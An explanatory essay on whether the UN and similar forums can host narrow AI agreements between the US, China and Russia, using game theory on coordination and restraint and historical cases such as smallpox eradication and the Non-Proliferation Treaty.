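# The United Nations and similar forums as places for narrow AI cooperation between rival powers

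## The forums and the rival powers

A multilateral forum is a standing body or recurring meeting where many governments address an issue under agreed rules. The United Nations and the organisations around it run dozens of them, and several now cover artificial intelligence. The United States, China and Russia take part in most of these forums while competing with one another over technology and military advantage. Observers disagree about whether the meetings ever change what governments do or mostly give them a public platform.

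Two events from autumn 2026 show the range of outcomes when rival powers negotiate over AI. In September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a UN General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a general text on AI governance that Russia had introduced and the United States and European Union opposed.

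The channel and the committee's text differ in subject as well as venue, so comparing them doesn't show that the rivals can deal with each other in private but not at the UN. The channel has two parties and one purpose, whereas the committee's text went to the whole UN membership and concerned how the world should discuss AI. The General Assembly can also agree on AI. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on the subject by full consensus, as Chatham House noted in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

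### What each kind of body can decide

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to members. These recommendations are not legally binding, even on states that voted for them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the exceptions, which concern the running of the UN itself: the regular budget, elections to UN councils, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. Article 22 also lets the Assembly create subsidiary bodies. The Assembly writes their mandates, which set what each body may discuss or draft, and by when. A majority can therefore create an AI panel over American objections, but it cannot require the American government to read the panel's report or act on it.

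The Security Council has far stronger powers but only fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can order states to cut economic relations or communications, and it can authorise force. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine votes and no permanent member voting against. The Council is the only UN organ that can bind every state, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto any decision that would bind them against their will. On AI, it could act against another country or an armed group if the three agreed. Otherwise it can hold public debates, which are not binding.

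At a treaty conference, governments negotiate a legal text or add to an existing one. The result can bind only the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it. A government can spend years shaping the wording and then decline to join. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons take place under one such treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Its specific prohibitions are in separate protocols, and each party chooses which to accept beyond a required minimum.

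The UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), are separate organisations with their own founding treaties. The Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* points out that each has its own membership, leadership and budget process. A quarrel in the General Assembly therefore need not stop an agency's work. An agency's powers depend on its treaty. The WHO's assembly can adopt certain health regulations that bind every member except those that opt out within a set time. ICAO sets standards for international flight, and a country that departs from one must notify the others. But much of what agencies publish is guidance, which governments may ignore.

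A standards body writes technical specifications, such as how to test a system or describe its data. The best known, the International Organization for Standardization, has national standards institutes as members, and engineers from companies do much of the drafting. Its standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a legislature cites one in a law, a buyer writes one into a contract, or a manufacturer needs one to make its product work with others. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure by requiring members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist. The ITU fits two of these categories because it is a UN agency whose members also negotiate voluntary technical standards.

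### Majority votes and the consensus rule

The General Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority of members present and voting. Recommendations on peace and security, along with a few other matters, need two thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes, so 79 votes in favor can be enough in a body of 193. If a state asks for a recorded vote, the UN publishes each country's yes, no or abstention.

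The General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, meaning without a vote, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student simulations. A state that dislikes parts of a text can still let it through and then explain its reservations. It can also demand a vote, in which case the majority decides.

The CCW and some other conferences apply a stricter consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. A lone objector can therefore block a decision there, while in the Assembly it can break the consensus but still be outvoted.

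Neither method solves the problem that rivals pose. The UN guide argues that because Assembly resolutions are not binding, broad agreement is the best way to get governments to carry them out, and that states outside the majority are less likely to do so. This is a serious limitation for AI because only a few countries host the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A hundred votes from countries without such companies will not change how anyone trains a model, though a divided vote does at least put governments' positions on record. Under the consensus rule, the rivals have at least examined and accepted whatever passes, but they may have accepted it because it says very little. The Assembly's ordinary practice of consensus has the same drawback. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think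 tank CSIS, described the text behind the annual dialogue as a "minimum common denominator" outcome.

### What the powers want

American policy on this subject changed sharply between 2024 and 2025. In 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the United States endorsed AI principles drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. Under Joe Biden, it joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The second Trump administration declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit in early 2025. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

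In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and warned of growing Chinese influence over them. It would rather have other countries adopt American chips, models and technical standards, so that American practice becomes the norm without a negotiation. Kratsios also dismissed talk of existential risk as an "ideological fixation". Staying out is a coherent choice for a government that doubts AI carries risks on that scale and expects a UN process to slow its own companies.

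It is less clear whether staying out serves the plan's own aim of countering China in international bodies. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected American withdrawal to increase China's influence within those organisations, but thought the organisations might become less important. If both happened, China would have more influence over less important bodies. Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, also observed that the administration had narrowed its work on AI safety and standards to cybersecurity and alignment (keeping a system's behaviour in line with its makers' intentions) rather than ending it. This leaves room for the September 2026 channel. The administration objects to global bodies setting general rules, and a direct arrangement with China about incidents needs no such body.

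China wants the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days after the American plan, treats the UN as the main forum and ties rule-making to closing the "digital divide" between rich and poor countries. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for norms and standards set by international consensus and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls on chips. China also insists on state control and non-interference. Chatham House noted that China worked with developing countries to promote strict sovereignty in earlier UN talks on digital policy. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Chinese government restated its preference for UN-centred rules in October 2026, in a document called the Xiong'an Vision.

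CSIS interprets China's enthusiasm for the UN as an attempt to weaken American leadership and win goodwill. This interpretation has considerable merit, since rules made by consensus would dilute the influence of whichever country is ahead. But a government can seek advantage from a rule and also be willing to follow it. China's general endorsement of UN leadership does not show whether it would accept a specific limit on its own AI programmes.

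Russia presents its position in similar language. Dmitry Chumakov, its deputy permanent representative to the UN, described AI as a technology for everyone and said that supporters of the Russian text wanted a digital future without dictation by a few states and corporations. Aleshin (2026) reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* that the drafters stressed that AI must not become the monopoly of chosen countries or companies and called for wider access for developing countries. But the text affirms the UN's leading role in AI discussions only outside the military field, according to Govorit Moskva's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*. Russia has also been among the states resisting UN action on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on them, while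 China abstained.

Developing countries have a grievance that does not depend on any of the three. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Iraq, speaking in September 2025 for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, asked the new UN dialogue to address gaps in computing infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. These countries therefore want both a seat and access to the technology, and a forum can provide the seat much more easily. Even then, Chatham House warned, some delegations would face travel, money and visa obstacles to attending meetings in Geneva and New York.

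These governments have their own aims, even when they vote with China or Russia. They tend to share a preference for sovereignty, and many argued that states should shape the new Scientific Panel, while many Western governments preferred a panel run independently by experts. The two sides of this disagreement don't match those of the American-Chinese rivalry, and the disagreement would exist without that rivalry.

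### Why the civilian bodies leave out military AI

The General Assembly's August 2025 mandate for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance explicitly excludes military uses. This partly reflects how the UN normally divides its work. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, the Assembly distributes its agenda among six main committees, with disarmament going to the First Committee and economic questions to the Second. The November 2026 text went through the Second. Autonomous weapons were already under discussion in the CCW, and CSIS takes the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to keep military AI in separate, security-focused forums.

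There is also a political argument for starting with civilian subjects. The permanent members of the Security Council disagree strongly about military AI, as do other well-armed states such as India, Israel and Turkey. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, written before the new bodies existed, Nabil advised the UN to build expertise and a reputation through civilian work before attempting the harder questions. Nabil, who works on technology policy at an American taxpayers' foundation, also opposed a single global AI agency, partly because arms control, human rights and development call for different institutions.

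This is sensible advice for getting a body started, but civilian and military AI are harder to separate than the committees' mandates suggest. Chatham House asked how the new bodies would treat dual-use systems, those with both civilian and military applications. Werbach gives the examples of an AI that finds unknown flaws in software and one persuasive enough to recruit spies. Both would be dangerous in hostile hands and useful to any intelligence service, and Werbach doubts that either the United States or China would give up such abilities. A civilian panel can describe the danger that a model poses to hospitals or banks, but its mandate excludes military uses of the same model, which may well be what the rival government fears most.

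### What counts as a narrow agreement

A narrow agreement covers one specified act, risk or technical matter and leaves the wider rivalry untouched. One example is the agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. It concerns a single decision, and each country kept its arsenal, alliances and AI programmes. The incident channel of September 2026 is another example. *Urgent* (2026), a report on the summit by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the channel beside a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Neither government had to settle its disputes over trade or technology first.

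The November 2026 text is too broad to count as narrow cooperation. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that its 13 points range from the UN's role to respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. A government could support all of them and still not know what it had to do differently. The number of signatories does not affect whether an agreement is narrow, so one among all 193 UN members would qualify if it dealt with, say, one test method or one prohibited use.

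Keeping an issue narrow does not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation here means that rivals accept a specific commitment and at least one of them acts differently because of it. Its opposite, posturing, means using a forum to win credit or allies, or to blame others, without changing one's own conduct. If neither the American nor the Chinese military ever meant to let software launch a nuclear weapon, the 2024 pledge may have changed nothing in practice, though it could still make a later change of mind more awkward. The incident channel can be judged more simply by whether officials use it when something goes wrong.

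## Why rivals cooperate on narrow subjects, and what a forum adds

Two governments that compete over AI can still both gain from an agreement about one part of it. Whether such an agreement lasts depends largely on what each would gain by breaking it. The political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished two types of problem in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). In a coordination problem, everyone gains from making the same choice, and no one gains by abandoning it afterward. In a collaboration problem, everyone gains from restraint, but each gains more by cheating while the others hold back.

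### Choosing a common standard

Suppose the United States and China both want software everywhere to recognise AI-generated video, which requires a common labelling format. Each has a format that its own companies already use. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | China uses format A | China uses format B |
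|---|---|---|
| **United States uses format A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **United States uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the formats differ, neither country's labels work abroad and both get nothing. The United States prefers format A and China prefers format B, but either would rather switch than be left with a format the other can't read. Once both use A, China's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it went back to B, so no inspections are needed. Stein calls agreements like this self-enforcing. A government that leaves one hurts itself immediately. It also leaves openly, usually to push the other towards a different standard. Stein's examples include the common railway gauge in Western Europe and the use of English when a pilot and an air traffic controller share no other language.

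The hard part is choosing between A and B. Governments can adopt a rule that always favours the same party, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful", or one that favours different parties at different times, like giving way to the car on the right at a crossroads. A rule of the first kind can lose support over time. For decades, countries broadcast on whatever radio frequencies they found free within internationally agreed bands. This worked until the bands began to fill up. Some developing countries then came to prefer a jammed frequency to none, because the other broadcaster might eventually give up, and they demanded planned allocation instead. For them, the coordination problem had become a collaboration problem. An AI standard could lose support in the same way if one country's companies began to see it as a way to shut them out.

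### Holding back together

Suppose that both countries would be safer if neither used AI to plant hidden code in the other's power grid. Each would like to be the only one able to black out its rival in a war, but each would rather that neither could do it than that both could.

| | China holds back | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

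Whatever China does, the United States gets more by cheating. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by cheating instead of 3, and if China cheats, it gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for China. So both cheat and get 1 each, though both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to hold back doesn't change the numbers in the table. Stein concluded that negotiators on such subjects must define cheating, and that each government must be confident it would spot cheating immediately. Governments can agree on a common video label without meeting either condition.

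### When repeated restraint holds

Rivals who deal with each other year after year have another reason not to cheat, because if one side cheats today, the other may stop showing restraint later. Simple algebra shows how strong this reason must be to prevent cheating.

Let T (temptation) be a government's payoff when it cheats and the other holds back, R (reward) its payoff when both hold back, and P (punishment) its payoff when both cheat. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. This weight reflects impatience and the chance that the arrangement will still matter by then. A payoff two periods away counts for d², and so on. Each government's rule is to hold back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then never to hold back again. Cheating stays hidden for k periods.

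A government that always holds back gets R in every period, which adds up to

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A government that cheats gets T for k periods, until the other finds out, and P in every period after that:

T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏP/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if the total from holding back is at least as large as the total from cheating. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), and rearranging gives

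dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in each period before discovery, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls afterwards. With the payoffs in the power-grid table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the fraction is 2/4, or 0.50. If the other side discovers cheating after one period, d must be at least 0.50. If discovery takes four periods, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.50, about 0.84. In both cases the government must care at least half as much about payoffs at the time of discovery as about present ones, but slower detection puts that time further away, so the government has to be more patient. If cheating could stay hidden forever, no value of d below 1 would be enough.

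Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived an equivalent condition for continuous time, in which the discount rate (a government's impatience) multiplied by the detection lag must stay below a limit. Halving the detection lag therefore helps exactly as much as halving the discount rate, and is probably easier.

The value of P also matters, because a government that expects to do well in an open race has little to fear from the end of restraint. If P were 2.5 instead of 1, d would have to reach 0.80 with one hidden period and about 0.95 with four. A government confident of its lead in AI may see its position roughly this way, and better monitoring would only partly offset the effect of the higher P.

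Stein doubts that repeated dealings alone can sustain restraint between states. The argument that they can holds only if the dealings have no foreseeable end, but states can be destroyed, and the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation outweighs any later benefit. The same doubt applies to AI if a government thinks the first country to build some powerful system would gain a permanent lead, because it would then see little future cooperation worth protecting. Rivals therefore have a reason to begin with subjects on which one undetected breach would not be decisive.

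The tables also rest on the assumption that each government cares about its own payoff, not its lead over the other. If each cared only about its lead, the two would have nothing to agree on over power grids, because mutual restraint and mutual cheating both give a lead of zero. Even the common video label would fail, because Format A would put the United States one point ahead and China would prefer incompatible formats, which leave the two level. Stein accepts that rivals of this kind have no common interest, but points out that in a world of many states, not every relationship can be purely competitive. Most governments probably fall somewhere in between and would let a rival gain something if they gained enough themselves.

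### How a narrower subject helps

Narrowing the subject can reduce T. If the two countries promised to keep AI out of all military hacking, a government that secretly broke the promise would have a whole class of operations to itself. It would gain less by breaking a promise that covered only power grids. Narrowing can also reduce k, if negotiators pick an act that the other side would notice quickly. Fearon notes that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests covered atmospheric tests partly because each side could easily detect them. The table below gives the smallest value of d at which restraint holds, with R = 3 and P = 1 throughout.

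| | Discovery after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 5** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| **T = 4** | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Narrowing the subject does not always help, though, because it usually reduces the benefits of restraint as well as the temptation to cheat. If T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, the gain from cheating and the gain from mutual restraint are both half their starting values, and the fraction is still 0.50. Negotiators should look for acts where cheating brings little advantage compared with the harm both sides avoid. Attacks on hospital computers are therefore better candidates for mutual restraint than attacks on air defence systems.

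Rivals may also shift their effort to whatever the agreement leaves out. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives an example from civil aviation, where governments that wanted to fix airline fares also had to stop airlines competing on food and seat comfort. A ban on tampering with power grids would be much less useful if both militaries tampered with water systems instead.

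### Bargaining over the terms

Fearon objects that most real agreements involve both of Stein's types. Governments have to choose among many possible deals, which they will rank differently, before they can enforce one. For example, a ban on tampering with power grids might or might not cover the supply to military bases, and it might forbid all intrusion or still allow spying. Bargaining over these terms resembles the choice between formats A and B, while enforcing them resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

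A government that cares about the future is easier to hold to an agreement, but it also has more reason to wait for better terms, since it would enjoy them for longer. In Fearon's model, two governments each hold out for the deal they prefer until one gives way. In one of his examples, each government's preferred deal is worth 20% more to it than the other deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest outcome the model allows, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. If they discount the future by only 5% a year, the same formula gives a 39% chance, and the average wait doubles from one year to two.

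Talks among many countries discourage this kind of holding out, because the others may go ahead without the country causing the delay. But this threat only works against countries the agreement doesn't need. A limit on frontier AI that left out either the United States or China would have little point, so neither has much reason to fear being excluded.

Fearon's model also offers an explanation for posturing. If leaders expect any deal on a subject to be unenforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may instead discuss how to make enforcement possible, not negotiate at all, or sign something vague "for various political purposes". A vague text may therefore be due more to the subject than to the diplomats' lack of skill.

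### What a forum adds

Joining the UN does not change any of the payoffs in these tables. Stein describes it as a place for discussion where membership itself does not constrain what governments decide. A forum can help only by changing something specific in the calculation, which it might do in several ways.

A forum can produce a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each government to expect the others to choose it. In the labelling example, a technical meeting could settle the matter by recommending format A, even if it were no better than format B, because every government would know that the others had seen the recommendation. The forum needn't be powerful or even formal. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that informal groupings are a low-risk place to find focal points, which governments can then put into effect themselves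 or through formal organisations. Governments turn to such groupings when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. A preference for ambiguity can be a warning sign, but ambiguity may also be what makes two suspicious governments willing to talk.

Shared information is useful for both types of problem. Koremenos and colleagues call collecting it the least intrusive task governments can give a central body. The International Monetary Fund publishes figures on its members' payments to and from other countries, so members don't each have to gather them. For AI, a common record of accidents could show governments that they face the same risk. The record would reduce k only if it covered the act governments had promised to avoid, and they are slow to disclose anything that could expose a weakness.

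A forum also has staff who work for neither rival. *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies centralisation and independence as the two properties that make formal organisations useful to states. Independence matters particularly when evidence is unclear. Under the rule used in the derivation, a single false alarm would end restraint for good. An outside body that both sides trusted could tell a real breach from an accident or a criminal's work before either rival retaliated.

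Such a body wouldn't need the power to punish. At the World Trade Organization, as Koremenos and colleagues explain, a central panel decides whether a country has broken the rules, and the injured country itself then retaliates within set limits. Rivals that would never let an international agency penalise them might accept this division of labour.

A forum also provides an audience. Abbott and Snidal see organisations partly as representatives of a community of states, through which governments express shared values and enforce commitments. Suppose that public blame took one point from an exposed cheat's payoff in every later period, so that P fell from 1 to 0 for that government. With discovery after four periods, the required d would fall from 0.84 to 0.80. Cutting the time to discovery from four periods to two, without any public blame, would lower it to 0.71. These numbers are made up,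 but they suggest that a government worried about cheating should care more about early detection than about how much condemnation follows.

An audience can also help during the bargaining. Fearon cites John Evans, a historian of trade talks, who concluded that delay made it more politically damaging for any country to appear responsible for failure, and that negotiators needed this pressure to reach agreement.

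Finally, a forum can give leaders political cover for concessions. An American president and a Chinese leader may each be unable to accept the other's draft, but both could accept nearly the same words from a Singaporean chair or a UN official. This makes it easier to concede first. Such cover is also the hardest of these benefits to document, since it works best when nobody can tell who gave way.

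Two governments can get some of this without a forum, by exchanging information privately or asking a third country to mediate. If only two parties matter and each can see what the other is doing, a forum adds little. It helps more when many countries have to adopt the same standard, or when neither rival trusts the other's account of what happened.

### Breadth against depth

Each additional member can make an agreement harder to write. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Adding members can reduce that depth. Suppose three countries would cut some harmful activity by at most 10, 30 and 50 units, and all members must make the same cut. Together they can agree on 10 each, for a total of 30. If the most reluctant country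 stays out, the other two can agree on 30 each, for a total of 60.

This arithmetic is a serious argument against negotiating restraint among 193 governments under the consensus rule. But it treats the three countries as interchangeable. If the reluctant one does most of the harm, a deeper agreement between the other two may achieve little. Koremenos and colleagues give a practical reason for including more countries, which is that those outside an agreement may undermine it. Negotiators can reduce the trade-off by giving members different duties, or by letting the states with the relevant technology agree first and inviting others to join later.

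Coordination problems mostly avoid the trade-off. A labelling format becomes more useful with each country that adopts it, and countries that join have no reason to cheat. The UN's size is therefore a much weaker objection to its work on technical standards than to its work on limits.

### Display and lost trades

The same audience that discourages governments from blocking an agreement can also reward speeches written for people outside the room. A delegate who denounces a rival may win more support at home or among developing countries than one who quietly agrees on a reporting form. Moving the detailed work into closed or informal meetings reduces this temptation, and governments can still adopt the result in public, but this does not help if they never wanted a result. Much also depends on what the audience can see, because evidence of a country's conduct gives observers a better basis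 for judging it than its vote alone.

Narrow subjects also have a drawback, because they leave countries less to trade. Diplomats use the term "issue linkage" for combining separate subjects in one bargain. Suppose one measure would gain the United States 3 points and lose China 1, and another would do the reverse. One country would reject each measure on its own, but the two together leave both countries 2 points better off. Koremenos and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Developing countries that want computing power and training from the AI talks could ask for a similar exchange, but an agreement confined to incident reports would include neither.

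Linking issues can make an agreement more stable by evening out its terms. In Fearon's model, lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break them.

Linkage can also spread disputes from one subject to another. If the United States and China tied an AI incident channel to American export controls on chips, a dispute over chips could close the channel just when officials needed it. It is probably better to link subjects only when a measure would fail without some compensation. No compensation is needed where both rivals already gain about equally, as they might from warning each other of an AI system out of control.

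### What good compliance can hide

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. Scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, took this as evidence that enforcement matters less than people suppose. In their view, most breaches come from unclear wording, a government's limited capacity, or social and economic changes it could not control. They recommend technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and openness about what each party is doing.

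Downs and colleagues accept the record of compliance but not the lesson drawn from it. They compare it to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals and then counts the wrong notes at concerts. If the count stays low, rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments tend to sign agreements they expect to keep, and these often ask little of them.

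Their tariff model quantifies how much enforcement deeper cuts need. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value the next period's payoff at 0.95 of the current one's. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut. As cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in real agreements. Most Cold War arms agreements left existing plans largely intact, while governments strengthened enforcement in world trade as trade rules became more demanding.

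A shallow agreement can still be worthwhile, as Downs and colleagues themselves allow, and a common standard may bring large benefits without any threat of punishment. Fearon adds that a shallow agreement does not prove that fear of cheating prevented a deeper one. Leaders may have failed to agree on terms, or one side may have expected to do better by waiting. He thinks these bargaining problems were a larger obstacle to American-Soviet arms control in the 1950s than fear of cheating.

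Neither reply shows that compliance is a good measure of success. If every government kept a promise to develop AI responsibly, that would be poor evidence that they would keep a limit on AI-assisted hacking. It is more useful to compare what each government does with what it would have done had it signed nothing.

### Four tests

Four tests help to separate cooperation from posturing.

1. **Both rivals accept the commitment.** A text that one of them opposes may still influence other countries, but it isn't an agreement between the rivals. The General Assembly committee's text of November 2026 fails here, because the United States voted against it.

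2. **The commitment names a specific act.** Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe "hard" law as precise and binding, with an outside party to apply it, and observe that governments often prefer something softer. For this test, precision matters more than legal force. A non-binding promise to report any power cut caused by an AI system within three days passes. A binding duty to "share information responsibly" would not.

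3. **Others can observe the act.** At a minimum the rival must be able to tell whether it happened, and how easily it can do so varies greatly between AI subjects. The American and Chinese pledge of 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands is weak on this point, since neither government can watch the other's launch procedures.

4. **Someone behaves differently.** Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, separates cooperation from harmony, in which governments pursuing their own interests already do what suits the others. Evidence of a change might be a cancelled programme, a new procedure, or a report that officials would previously have kept to themselves.

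Observers can apply the first three tests on the day of signing, but the fourth may take years and always involves some guesswork about what would have happened otherwise. The fourth test is easiest to apply to a common standard. If China replaced its own video label with the American one, anyone could see the change, but signing would change nothing if both countries already used the American label.

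## What earlier agreements between rivals show

It can take decades to find out whether an agreement changed what its parties did. Historians have had decades to study several agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached through UN bodies, and about ten years to study UN rules on hacking that China also accepted. The results range from the eradication of a disease to a treaty that one of its two main drafters violated on a huge scale.

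### Smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, to rid the world of smallpox. He wanted every country where the disease still circulated to vaccinate its whole population within five years, and he offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. According to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, the WHO's Canadian director general had already suggested eradication in 1953, but the United States thought it too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had by then walked out of the organisation.

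The Soviet government had ended smallpox transmission at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from neighbouring countries. It also had a political motive for proposing eradication. The United States paid for much of the WHO's main campaign at the time, against malaria, and took much of the credit. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, a history of the smallpox programme, Manela describes Zhdanov's proposal as a bid to seize the initiative. The American delegation showed little interest. The Assembly endorsed eradication in 1959 without setting aside any money, and for several years the programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

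The United States changed its position in 1965, mostly for reasons other than Soviet persuasion. The malaria campaign was failing as mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. American epidemiologists had come to consider smallpox a better target, because it had no animal carrier and nearly everyone who caught it showed symptoms. The Vietnam War was damaging the country's reputation, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show international goodwill. Eradication would also save the United States money. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, the country was spending $15 million to $20 million a year to keep the disease out. It eventually put $32 million into the global campaign, which it could recover within about two years of ending vaccination at home.

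The properly funded campaign began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing around two million people a year. The United States provided much of the money, more than 100 technical staff and the director, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses. About 40 other countries contributed $28 million, and more than 150,000 local health workers did most of the fieldwork.

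It was easy to check whether the two powers had delivered their vaccine. Checking for the disease was also fairly easy, because field staff could recognise the rash, and laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow shared the advanced analysis of specimens. When some of the Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson resolved the problem privately with Soviet officials. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and an international commission certified eradication two years later.

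The WHO helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on smallpox, but it did not create their common interest. For seven years after passing a Soviet-sponsored resolution, it had almost no programme because the United States did not want one. Once both powers did, the WHO gave them staff, access to countries that might have turned away an American or Soviet team, and what Manela calls a "neutral receptacle for the credit". Manela also thinks it helped that senior politicians lost interest after approving the programme, which left health officials free to run it.

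Both governments used the smallpox programme to show off, and some American officials told domestic audiences that fighting disease was a way to fight communism. But governments can join a programme to win prestige and still do what they promised, if the prestige comes from doing it. Smallpox was also an unusually easy subject for cooperation, because neither power lost anything when the other vaccinated more people.

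### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear weapons were at the centre of the Cold War, so cooperation over them is harder to explain. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. Soviet leaders were sceptical, but *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* finds that they joined the talks because they wanted influence and scientific contacts and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its safeguards are inspections and records meant to show that nobody is diverting material from peaceful reactors into bombs. The Soviet Union at first backed India and other countries that opposed the safeguards. Sokov (2018), in *Once and Future Partners*, dates Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection to 1965.

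The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended these safeguards to all its members without nuclear weapons, which promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspection. Members that already had nuclear weapons promised not to transfer them, and agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for overlapping reasons. Soviet leaders feared a nuclear West Germany and, increasingly, a nuclear China, according to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*, which draws on minutes of their meetings with Romanian leaders. American officials also worried about West Germany, as well as Israel and India. The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO fleet with multinational crews and nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union thought would bring West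 Germany too close to controlling nuclear weapons. The United States gave up the plan and accepted a ban on transferring control of nuclear weapons. In return, it could keep its own nuclear weapons in allied countries.

The formal venue for negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. The two powers met privately to write the text and presented identical drafts in August 1967, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes. Both drafts left the article on safeguards, which would cover inspections, blank. West European governments already had a joint inspection agency, Euratom, and wanted to keep the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) out. The Soviet Union distrusted Euratom because all its members belonged to NATO. According to a negotiating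 history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, the IAEA ran the only international inspection system that both superpowers had helped to build. They eventually agreed to put Euratom's work under the IAEA.

Other countries then pressed for changes, and the non-aligned states got an article on disarmament. Romania wanted much more and told its Soviet ally that the treaty should be tied to disarmament and to guarantees against nuclear attack. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko answered that solving every problem at once was unrealistic.

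The choice of procedure also mattered. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records the Soviet negotiator Alexei Roshchin saying that the committee could not endorse the treaty without unanimity, but the two chairmen could still report it to the General Assembly. The Assembly could vote without needing unanimity, and in June 1968 it commended the treaty with 95 votes in favour.

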